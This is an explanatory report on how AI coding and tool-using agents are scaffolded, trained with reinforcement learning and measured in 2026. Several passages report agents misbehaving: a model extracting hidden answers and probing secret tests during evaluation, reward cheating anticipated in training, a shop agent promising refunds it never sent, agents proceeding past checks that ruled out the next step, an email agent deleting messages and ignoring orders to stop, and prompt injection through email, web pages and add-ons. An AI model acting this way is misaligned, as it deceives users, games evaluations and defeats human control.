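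The simplest scaffold can use the most tokens. Claude Code sends the model 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions at every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends only 800. With GLM-5.3 Flash, Liu and Han found that a solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no clear gain in success. But DeepSeek V4 Flash needed 141 steps per task in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code. Because mini-SWE-agent never shortens its record of earlier steps, each extra step also increased the number of tokens in the next one, and mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens.

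These costs complicate any claim that the scaffold hardly matters. A user with a fixed budget could spend the savings on more attempts or a stronger model. For an agent that has to run for days, a 40-fold difference in cost may determine whether anyone can afford to run it.

### Models trained for one scaffold

Dividing the credit between model and scaffold assumes that they are separate, which is less true when a developer trains a model inside the scaffold it will later use. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) applied the same reinforcement learning to a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, in three scaffolds that gave it different amounts of support with household tasks. After training on the easy tasks, the model completed 23% of a wider set in the scaffold with the least support, 34% in the middle one and 63% in the one with the most. The extra support may have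 helped the model during training, during the final test, or both.

Such training can also tie a model to its scaffold. *DCAS* (2026) tested open models trained for programming in scaffolds they had not been trained in, and every model did worse in at least one of them. In the worst case, a model's score fell from 49.7% to 20.4% in mini-SWE-agent. The models did not show the same gap between scaffolds before this extra training, so the training must have caused it. *CoTrace* (2026) developed a model and its scaffold together. A version of the model trained on examples fixed 35.0% of bugs in its own scaffold but 24.7% in mini-SWE-agent, where it often finished without submitting any change to the code.

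Tests with a fixed scaffold could be less reliable if a model was trained in a different one. If Anthropic trains Claude inside Claude Code, Claude's score in mini-SWE-agent may understate what it can do in Claude Code, and some of the improvement attributed to the model may be due to the scaffold it was trained in. Gundlach and colleagues suspect this effect because Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on one benchmark, but they could not demonstrate it. They suggest that it would favour large companies, since outsiders can't retrain a frontier model to fit their own scaffold.

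So far, the strongest models don't seem to depend on their makers' scaffolds. Claude Opus 5.5 fixed 36 or 37 of the hardest bugs when run in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On easier bugs, Claude Code led by about 2 points. Vals AI measured higher scores in mini-SWE-agent than in the makers' own products. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Claude Code, while GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in Codex. In programming, at least, someone who pays for access to a frontier model can get nearly all of its measured ability with a free scaffold.

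## What does it take to train a language model to act?

The models that did best in mini-SWE-agent's simple loop had already been trained for this kind of work, through reinforcement learning on many tasks that a computer could grade. American laboratories publish few details of this training, so much of what outsiders know about it comes from several Chinese companies that release open models and describe their methods at length.

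### Practice with a checkable result

One round of agent training has five steps, according to AI Engineer (2026), which runs conferences for software developers:

1. The training software gives the model a task.
2. The model replies, often with a request to run some code.
3. The scaffold runs the code. On longer tasks it returns the result to the model, and steps 2 and 3 repeat.
4. A grader scores the outcome.
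5. The training software uses the score to change the network's adjustable numbers.

Steps 2 and 3 are the ordinary agent loop. The other steps require an environment, which consists of a task, a sandbox (an isolated computer where the model can't damage anything), and a program that checks whether the model succeeded.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its model of the same name, explains how to make such environments in bulk. DeepSeek collected millions of problem reports from GitHub, each paired with the code change that resolved it. An agent running on DeepSeek's own model then installed each project and the other software it needed. DeepSeek kept an environment only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no passing tests. This left tens of thousands of environments in at least eight programming languages. Each environment's tests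 can grade new attempts to fix its bug.

### Four attempts at one task

DeepSeek trains its models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. The model makes $G$ attempts, $o_1, \dots, o_G$, at a task $q$, and the grader gives them rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$. The advantage of an attempt is how much better it did than the average of its group:

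$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j.$$

Suppose a model tries four times to fix a bug, and the first and last attempts pass the tests. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1 and their average is 0.5, so the advantages are +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. Leaving out some safeguards, the training software then moves the network's numbers $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{\hat{A}_i}{G\,|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t}).$$

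Here $o_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token of attempt $i$, $o_{i,<t}$ is everything before it, and $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in the attempt. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction of change in the parameters $\theta$ that makes this token more likely. The update moves the parameters in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. In the example, each successful attempt has a total weight of $0.5/4 = 0.125$, spread evenly over its tokens. After the update, the model is a little more likely to write what it wrote in attempts 1 and 4, and a little less likely to write what it wrote in 2 and 3.

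The safeguards keep any one update small. If a token in a successful attempt had a probability of 10%, the method might stop rewarding further increases once it reaches 12%. A separate penalty grows as the model moves away from a reference version of itself.

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, because all the advantages are then zero. The same happens if every attempt succeeds. If the model solves a task with probability $p$, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

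$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

With four attempts, the chance of getting both successes and failures is 87.5% for a task that the model solves half the time and about 4% for one that it solves 1% of the time. So developers need tasks that suit the model's current level. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, selected mathematics and logic problems of moderate difficulty for this reason, as it explains in *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025). DeepSeek threw out every invented task that its model failed 100 times in a row.

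### Which step deserved the credit?

In the formula above, every token in an attempt has the same advantage. If a model spends ten steps on pointless searches and then fixes the bug, the update makes the searches more likely too. If it takes 99 sensible steps and ruins the result with the hundredth, the update makes all 100 less likely.

Over many attempts, these mistakes partly cancel out, because sensible steps turn up more often in successes than in failures. But the signal is weak when a task is long and each step matters only a little. If one choice raises the chance of success from 45% to 55%, detecting that difference at two standard errors would take about 200 attempts with the choice and 200 without it. If the choice raises success by only one percentage point, it would take about 20,000 of each. A network doesn't have to learn each choice separately, since a habit such as reading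 the error message helps with thousands of tasks. Still, this weak signal is why agent training needs so many attempts. Long attempts are also expensive to run, since the model may work for hours and receive only a single score at the end.

One remedy is to give feedback on every token. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) describes on-policy distillation, in which a weaker model (the student) makes its own attempts and a stronger one (the teacher) scores each token. Moonshot used a version of this for Kimi K3, its July 2026 model. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, the reward depends on the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for a token to the student's. If the teacher gives a command a probability of 60% and the student gives it 20%, the ratio is 3 and the student's reward for that command is positive. The student learns which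 of its steps were good without having to infer it from the final result. But somebody has to train the teacher first, and Kimi K3's teachers learned by ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Examples to start from

If a model almost never completes a task, reinforcement learning has almost no successes to reinforce, so developers usually begin with imitation. They collect successful runs and train the model to predict them token by token. In the GRPO formula, this is roughly like setting the advantage to 1 for every successful run and leaving out the failures. Imitation alone leaves a model poorly prepared to recover from its own mistakes, but it can raise the success rate enough for reinforcement learning to work.

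There are few public records of people using software tools step by step, so Moonshot generated its own for Kimi K2. It took descriptions of more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub and had language models invent over 20,000 more, for fields such as financial trading and robot control. It then generated thousands of agents with different instructions and sets of tools, and wrote tasks for each agent with criteria for success. One language model played the user, and another program simulated the tools, including occasional failures. A judge model compared each run with the criteria, and Moonshot kept only the runs that met them for training. For programming, it used real sandboxes and tests because simulation would be a poor substitute.

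DeepSeek needed a model that reasons between tool calls, but it had separate examples of reasoning and of tool use. It wrote a prompt that asked for both at once. The model followed this pattern unreliably, but it occasionally produced a good run, and that was enough to start reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used these agent tasks:

| Kind of task | Tasks | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 50,275 | Questions written by models, with a real search engine |
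| Fixing software | 24,667 | Problem reports and code from GitHub |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Existing problems in mathematics, logic and data science |
| General tasks | 4,417 | Invented tasks in 1,827 invented environments |

The general tasks are hard to do but easy to check. In one, the agent must plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating any city, hotel, restaurant or attraction, and the second day's meal budget depends on the price of that day's hotel. Finding a plan that fits requires searching a huge number of combinations, but a short program can check a plan. DeepSeek had an agent write the data, the tools, the task and the checker, then make the task harder step by step. On a sample of 50 such tasks, the model used to create them succeeded 12% of the time, and GPT-5 succeeded 62% of the time.

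Not every task has a checker that is hard to fool. According to codepointer, Moonshot assumed that Kimi K3 would cheat and designed its rewards accordingly. For instance, when the task was to speed up a program for graphics chips, Moonshot penalised the model for storing earlier inputs or calculating less precisely. Moonshot gave the model no reward for a website that failed to build or only looked finished.

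### What laboratories spend

The number of sandboxes gives some idea of how fast this work has grown. Moonshot's system for Kimi K2 could run over 10,000 at once in mid-2025. The video company Kuaishou reports tens of thousands for its coding model in *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), and a single DeepSeek cluster can run hundreds of thousands, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Tencent starts millions a day for agent training, according to Tan, Liu and Chen's *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (2026). Moonshot created 51 million sandboxes to train and evaluate Kimi K3, from about 1.5 million different starting setups.

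Running agents during training takes specialised engineering. Kimi K3's agents crashed the operating system underneath ordinary sandboxes, so Moonshot gave each agent its own virtual machine. A sandbox could spend about 98% of its time waiting for the model's next reply, so Moonshot built a system that pauses it while it waits. Attempts also vary greatly in length. Moonshot suspends the slowest ones so they don't hold up the whole round, then continues them in the next round, when the model has changed slightly.

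The largest cost is probably the computing power for the model itself. DeepSeek spent more than 10% as much on reinforcement learning for V3.2 as on pretraining, the initial training on text. It estimated that pretraining V3, an earlier model in the same line, cost about $5.3 million in rented computing time. If V3.2's pretraining cost about the same, its reinforcement learning cost more than half a million dollars, not counting salaries, failed experiments or the work of building environments. Agent training was only part of that, because DeepSeek's figure also includes reinforcement learning for reasoning. Moonshot used no more than a few hundred graphics chips for its experiments with Kimi K3's longest attempts, of up to a million tokens, which a well-funded start-up could afford but a hobbyist could not.

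Staff numbers are harder to find, and author lists are only a crude guide. The bibliography of *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) lists nearly 200 authors for the Kimi K2 report and over 300 for the report on its successor, K2.5, but many of them will have worked on other parts of the model.

Laboratories also tend to train for each kind of work separately. DeepSeek trained specialist versions of V3.2 for six fields, including software, web search and general agent tasks, and used their output to train the final model. Kuaishou did much the same with five fields. DeepSeek kept the approach for V4 but used on-policy distillation to merge the specialists. Kimi K3 had nine teachers, one for each combination of three fields and three levels of reasoning effort.

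### One skill at a time?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel sees all this effort as a sign of weakness. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argued that laboratories were "baking in" skills one by one, helped by a supply chain of companies that build training environments for navigating a web browser or making financial models in Excel. People don't have to rehearse every program they might use. He wrote that this training would soon be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do, and that if they were not, AI able to do nearly all knowledge work was not imminent. He quoted the researcher Beren Millidge, who wrote that companies had spent billions of dollars on experts to write questions with model answers. Millidge compared this to the expert systems of earlier decades, which relied on specialists to put their knowledge into rules.

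Patel's best example is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a certain kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel agreed that it probably would be, but the biologist's job consists of hundreds of such small judgements, which differ between laboratories and from day to day. Building a training pipeline for each would cost more than it saved.

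He considered the objection that teaching a skill once, in training, is more efficient than having every copy of the model relearn it for every customer. He accepted this for common tools such as browsers and terminals, but thought that much of most jobs is specific to one company. A reader raised the more serious objection that training on sufficiently varied environments might produce a general ability to act, just as pretraining on enormously varied text gave models a general understanding of the world without anyone teaching them the facts one at a time. The model could then learn the details of a new job from its context and its own notes.

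In an experiment that bears on this disagreement, DeepSeek took V3.2 after its imitation stage and applied reinforcement learning only on the invented general tasks. The model improved substantially on three tests of tool use, including one that simulated customer service, even though its training had not included the tests' environments or tools. An earlier model, V3.2-Exp, had practised acting only in programming and web search, which did not improve its results on the same tests.

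Skill with made-up travel databases carried over to other tools, but skill in fixing software did not carry over to customer service. The first result counts against a strict version of Patel's argument, in which each tool needs its own training, but the second suggests that he was right about the broader gaps between kinds of work. This is only one experiment, and the comparison is not clean because V3.2-Exp had also had reinforcement learning for reasoning and for human preferences. Programming has the most bug reports, tests and error messages to learn from, so if agent skills transfer poorly from programming to other work, progress on coding benchmarks will overstate how easy it is to make agents for other jobs.

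Patel also cited Toby Ord, who estimated from OpenAI's published charts that reinforcement learning might need a million times more computing power to match the gain from one GPT generation to the next. Agents still improved greatly in the following year, so the estimate was a poor guide to how soon they would improve. Their progress doesn't refute it, though, because better base models and methods also contributed.

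### Seventy-eight examples and $2,000

Some small teams have made good agents for very little money. *LIMI* (2025), short for "less is more for intelligent agency", reports on a model trained on only 78 carefully chosen examples. It averaged 57.2% on tests of tool use, programming and scientific computing. Three models trained on other collections did worse:

| Training data | Examples | Average score |
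|---|---|---|
| LIMI | 78 | 57.2% |
| Claude Code-style runs | 260 | 39.2% |
| Web tasks | 7,610 | 33.7% |
| Programming tasks | 10,000 | 40.9% |

All four started from GLM-4.5, a large open model that its developer, Zhipu, had already trained for agent work, as the title of its technical report indicates. This makes it very unlikely that 78 examples taught the model how to act. More probably, they showed it which of its existing behaviors to use. The number of examples has no clear relation to the scores in the table, which fits this explanation. The comparison also makes LIMI look better than it should if the other collections were bad.

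SERA, a family of coding agents from the Allen Institute for AI, cost somewhat more. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*, Tim Dettmers (2026) describes having far less to work with than is usual for training coding agents. He had five researchers and 32 graphics chips, later increased to 96. His team did not have the resources to build environments with working tests, so they looked for a way to train agents without them.

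Dettmers's team took a working program, picked a function at random, and told an existing model that there was a bug somewhere downstream from it. Usually there was no bug, and the model found something else to improve, such as a missing check or misleading documentation. The team then had a model write a bug report based on that change, and had the existing model try again from the report alone. If the second change overlapped enough with the first, they kept the run as training data without checking whether the code worked. Dettmers found that training on such partly incorrect data still gave good results, and a colleague told him this was common in reinforcement learning too.

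The finished 32-billion-parameter model fixed 49.5% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified with a context window of 32,000 tokens and 54.2% with 64,000, according to *SERA* (2026). Data and training together took 40 GPU-days and cost $2,000. Based on how scores rose with more training data, the team estimated that its method could match SkyRL, an earlier open project that used reinforcement learning, at 1/26 of the cost. For about $1,300, a company can produce 8,000 runs on its own code and adapt the model to that code.

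These scores are close to the 52.8% that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached in mini-SWE-agent, though the scaffolds differ. A team of five thus got within about a year of the frontier for $2,000. But the runs the model was trained on came from GLM-4.5-Air, a smaller relative of the model behind LIMI. The trained model roughly matched this teacher and could surpass it only on private code that the teacher had never seen. The $2,000 paid for copying abilities that Zhipu had already paid to develop. The trained model also had some odd habits, such as trying to submit its changes after a few rounds whether or not the user was ready.

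The starting model matters, as Dettmers's earlier work shows. In 2024 he tried to get an 8-billion-parameter model to fix bugs, but it fixed almost none. It kept misspelling function names and leaving tool calls unfinished. Software that corrected these errors helped raise its score to 24% without any training. Later, training on 500 examples was enough to make models of this size nearly as good as frontier models at finding the right place in a program, but learning to edit the code took many more.

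The start-up Applied Compute, which sells this kind of training, reports a similar pattern with a much larger model. It says it trained a coding agent from Kimi K3 within a day to a level that a model about a ninth of the size took several days to reach. If this holds generally, each better base model shortens the remaining agent training.

### Does training create the ability or bring it out?

Whether agent training is easy depends partly on what it does to a model. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University argued that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already find. They compared models before and after training by giving both many attempts at the same problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

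$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Suppose an untrained model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves one of them 90% of the time and the other never. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the untrained one 5%. With 100 attempts per problem, the trained model still solves only one, while the untrained model very probably solves both, since its chance of solving each is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%.

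Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but with enough attempts the original models caught up and often solved more problems. The researchers concluded that the training had made the models more reliable at problems they could already solve, but had narrowed the range of problems they could solve at all. Training a model to imitate a stronger one, however, could add solutions that the original did not have.

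Xumeng Wen and colleagues objected that a model can reach the right answer to a mathematics problem by guessing after faulty reasoning, which becomes likely over hundreds of attempts. When they counted only answers with sound reasoning, the trained models kept their advantage. Researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer than usual and on more varied problems, including logic puzzles. It then solved some problems that the original model had failed at every attempt. Both replies suggest that Yue and colleagues' result depends on the length of training and how success is measured, rather than reflecting a general limit of reinforcement learning.

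The dispute is mainly about short problems, and the distinction matters much less in practice on long tasks. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time and can't correct mistakes, it will complete a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it will succeed 37% of the time. By the standard of Yue and colleagues, the model already had the ability before training, since enough attempts would have produced a success. But the ability would have been useless in practice, and GRPO could not have reinforced it because nearly every group of attempts would have failed completely. Developers get around this by starting with imitation or shorter tasks and moving on to harder ones as the model improves.

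If agent training mainly brings out abilities that pretraining created, a strong question-answering model is already close to being an agent, and a small team with the right examples can make it one. That would support Bengio's worry about oracles. If the training creates much of the ability, competent agents will first come from the few companies that can pay for millions of sandboxes. LIMI and SERA fit the first possibility but can't establish it, because they depend on models that already had agent training. A better test would give the same 78 examples to an equally knowledgeable model with no agent training. Such models are becoming scarce, since developers now mix agent data into training from an early stage. The answer matters less to someone who wants an agent today, because once a company has published the weights of a trained agent, other people can copy or adapt its skills for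 a few thousand dollars, however much they cost to create.

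## How much can agents do on their own in 2026?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of about an hour, meaning METR expected it to complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person that long. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours.

### From one hour to twelve

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
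| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first four estimates date from January 2026. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6 dropped from 14.5 hours to 12, so the figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are probably a little too high.

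From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. METR (2026) found that the horizon has grown faster among newer models, doubling every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Over a year, doubling every 89 days multiplies the horizon by 17, compared with about 3.3 for doubling every seven months.

Agents improved faster than forecasters expected. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be around 24 hours. Seven weeks later, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that this prediction already felt much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had come out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had more than double its horizon.

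However, a tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans adds more difficulty for AI at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For the models, 30-minute tasks were barely harder than two-minute tasks, but above half an hour difficulty rose steadily again. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4o had a horizon of about five minutes, so part of the rapid growth since 2024 came from crossing this easier range. The rise from two hours for o3 to twelve for Opus 4.6 did not, because both horizons are above that range.

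### Past the end of the scale

METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of its 228 tasks are that long, as The Decoder pointed out, and none is longer than 30 hours. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It estimated the times for the others, and it calculates that about one estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of four.

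There are so few long tasks that a handful can greatly affect the result. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving these out cuts the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. The drop is almost entirely due to the model's high scores on a few public machine learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these problems, and the scores seem legitimate.

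Cheating makes the newest measurements even harder to interpret. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests checked. The estimate of its horizon depends on how METR counts these runs:

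| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

The pace of growth is more certain than the time horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for people who had tried a task and failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Counting the failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because using only the successful times underestimates the difficulty of tasks that some professionals fail. The doubling time could also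 be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which the public data can't rule out.

### Four times out of five

An agent that fails every other time is of little use for work that nobody checks. The curve METR fits to its results also gives the horizon at other levels of reliability. If $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve, an agent succeeds with probability $p$ on tasks of length

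$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of roughly 0.6. On the same curve, its 90% horizon would be 18 minutes and its 99% horizon 20 seconds. The 99% figure is not credible, because the curve fits very easy tasks badly. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more tasks, nearly all of them very short.

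Reliable work has still become longer. In August 2025, the forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted METR's 80% horizon for GPT-5, which was 25 minutes, against 20 for the previous best models. Opus 4.6 nearly tripled that within six months, although METR had changed its tasks in between. (Its 50% horizon grew about fivefold over the same period.)

Running an agent several times and keeping the best result helps less than one might expect. Of the tasks near its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always solved about a third and never solved another third. Suppose that it solves each of the others half the time. One attempt then succeeds on 50% of all tasks. With four attempts, the share that it solves at least once is

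$$\frac13 + \frac13\left(1 - \frac{1}{2^4}\right) \approx 65\%,$$

and no number of attempts brings it above 67%. If every task were an even gamble, four attempts would be enough for 94%. The user also needs a way to tell which attempt was right.

### Work that a program can't grade

METR's original tasks are mostly tidy software work, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

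In November 2026, METR published a wider set of tests, including longer tasks and some that call for judgement, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, one task was to design a new test for AI systems. METR's researchers found none of the models' designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they had improved at designing tests. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

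In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data center. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stay with their first attempt, and they struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to check its own report would not have solved the problem.

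An average of 82% suggests a draft that an employee could finish, which is still far from work that nobody needs to review. The score also reflects only one employer's standards, which is a narrow sample.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, covers a wider range of jobs. Its 240 projects include animations, architectural drawings, video games and data analysis. Freelancers had already completed the projects, which took them nearly 29 hours each on average. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Judges found that almost half of the submissions were of poor quality, more than a third were incomplete, and some consisted of files that would not open.

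Those results are over a year old, and the agents behind them had horizons of a few hours at most, so 2.5% is not a fair estimate for agents in late 2026. But agents in 2025 already fixed most of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified while failing almost every freelance project. Most of the projects produced something that a person has to judge by looking or listening, and an agent working in a shell gets no error message for flaws like a bad-looking animation.

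Agents now have less trouble using ordinary software through the screen. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0, a test of this ability, taking about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had completed 65.7%, taking about 75 minutes per task.

### Carrying on regardless

Agents often continue when the evidence shows they should stop. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 97 tasks from industrial quality control. For example, an agent might have to find out why a factory's parts vary in size. It must first check the measuring instrument. If the instrument causes more than 30% of the variation, or can't distinguish at least five sizes, further analysis is worthless and the agent should stop or get better data.

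For 40 decision points, Peng and colleagues prepared both data that called for continuing and data that called for stopping or changing course, so an agent could not score well by always stopping. The 13 models they tested, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3, were right 92% of the time when they should have continued and 19% of the time when they should have stopped or changed course.

The agents had usually done the check correctly. In 272 cases, an agent reported the right result and that result ruled out the next step, but in 201 of them the agent took the wrong route anyway. The scoring is strict, since running a forbidden analysis counts as an error even if the agent leaves it out of the report. Experts therefore also read a sample of the final reports. They estimated that in 47% of such cases (interval 31% to 61%), the report contained conclusions based on invalid evidence.

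Peng and colleagues then told the agents explicitly that they could stop. The top-ranked agent's accuracy rose from 23% to 79% when it should have stopped or changed course, but fell from 82% to 67% on all decisions where it should have continued. The other 12 agents stayed below 50% on the decisions to stop. Someone reading only the finished report would have trouble noticing the error, because every calculation in it may be right.

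### Running a business for a year

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has them run a simulated vending machine in a test called Vending-Bench. The agent emails suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Each step is simple, but the agent has to stay coherent over thousands of them.

In the first version, from February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with more money on average than a human player. But every model had runs in which it misread a delivery date or forgot an order and never recovered. In one run, Claude decided the business had closed, saw that it was still being charged the daily fee, and tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime. These breakdowns did not coincide with the context window filling up, so a larger window would probably not have prevented them.

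The second version lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. Agents start with $500. Gemini 3 Pro finished with an average of about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 the following February. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000. By early 2026, the best agents could keep a simple simulated business going for a year, but they earned far less than a good strategy could. Opus 4.6 made some of its money dishonestly, for example by promising refunds that it did not send.

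Real customers were harder for agents to handle than simulated ones. In Anthropic's Project Vend, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month in 2025 and lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they had cost and let employees talk it into discounts. Anthropic then switched to newer models and gave the agent better tools and fixed procedures, such as looking up costs before quoting a price. By December 2025, the shop mostly made money. The agent was still gullible, though. It was willing to sign a contract to buy onions later at a fixed price until someone pointed out that US law has banned onion futures since 1958.

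### How long people let agents run

Agents seldom run for close to 12 hours at a time. They are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, and users mostly give them much smaller jobs. In data Anthropic published in February 2026, half of the turns in Claude Code (stretches of work between one human message and the next) lasted less than about 45 seconds. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

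This growth was smooth and did not jump when Anthropic released a new model, as it should have if the models' abilities were all that held users back. Users also had to learn how far they could trust the agent. New users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had apparently moved from approving every action to watching and interrupting when something went wrong.

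AI labs give their own agents longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

OpenAI reported in November that its agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs, but failed 75% of the complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of computing on coding agents in a day. OpenAI also found that its models did worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original tasks.

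By late 2026, agents can work unattended on jobs with a clear goal and results that are easy to check, such as fixing a bug that has tests, watching a training run or updating customer records. Even on these jobs, a failure rate of one in five is common for tasks of an hour or more. People still need to choose what is worth doing, notice when the data can't support a conclusion, and judge work whose quality no program can measure. They also need to be involved in purchases, deletions and messages to strangers, because a single mistake may be impossible to undo.

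### From Auto-GPT to OpenClaw

OpenClaw is the closest thing to a repeat of the Auto-GPT experiment with better models. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025, and it became famous under its present name in early 2026. It is an open-source scaffold that runs on the user's computer and calls whichever model the user chooses, such as Claude or GPT. Users send it instructions through chat apps. It stores its memory in text files and can run shell commands and control a browser. By default, it also checks every half hour whether it should act on any standing instructions.

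OpenClaw has much in common with Auto-GPT. One programmer without access to any model's internals wrote OpenClaw's first version, and it passed 100,000 stars on GitHub within weeks of becoming popular. Its scaffold adds some useful features, especially regular wake-ups, which let it pursue a goal for weeks without a new prompt. But anyone could have added a timer and a folder of notes in 2023. The greater change was in the models, which had extensive training in using tools by the time OpenClaw appeared. Auto-GPT's users had complained that it searched the web in circles all night, whereas OpenClaw's users had it sort their email, book appointments and write software.

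OpenClaw's failures were also more serious than Auto-GPT's. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to delete and to wait for her approval before deleting them. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the scaffold had to summarise the record of the run, and the summary left out the instruction to wait. The agent began deleting messages and ignored the orders to stop that she sent from her phone, so she had to run to the computer. Auto-GPT could lose an instruction just as easily, but it rarely got far enough into a task for this to matter.

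OpenClaw also gives attackers a way to get users' passwords and private files, which the assistant needs to be useful. An agent that reads email and web pages can mistake text in them for instructions from its user. Security researchers soon found hundreds of malicious add-ons in OpenClaw's public directory.

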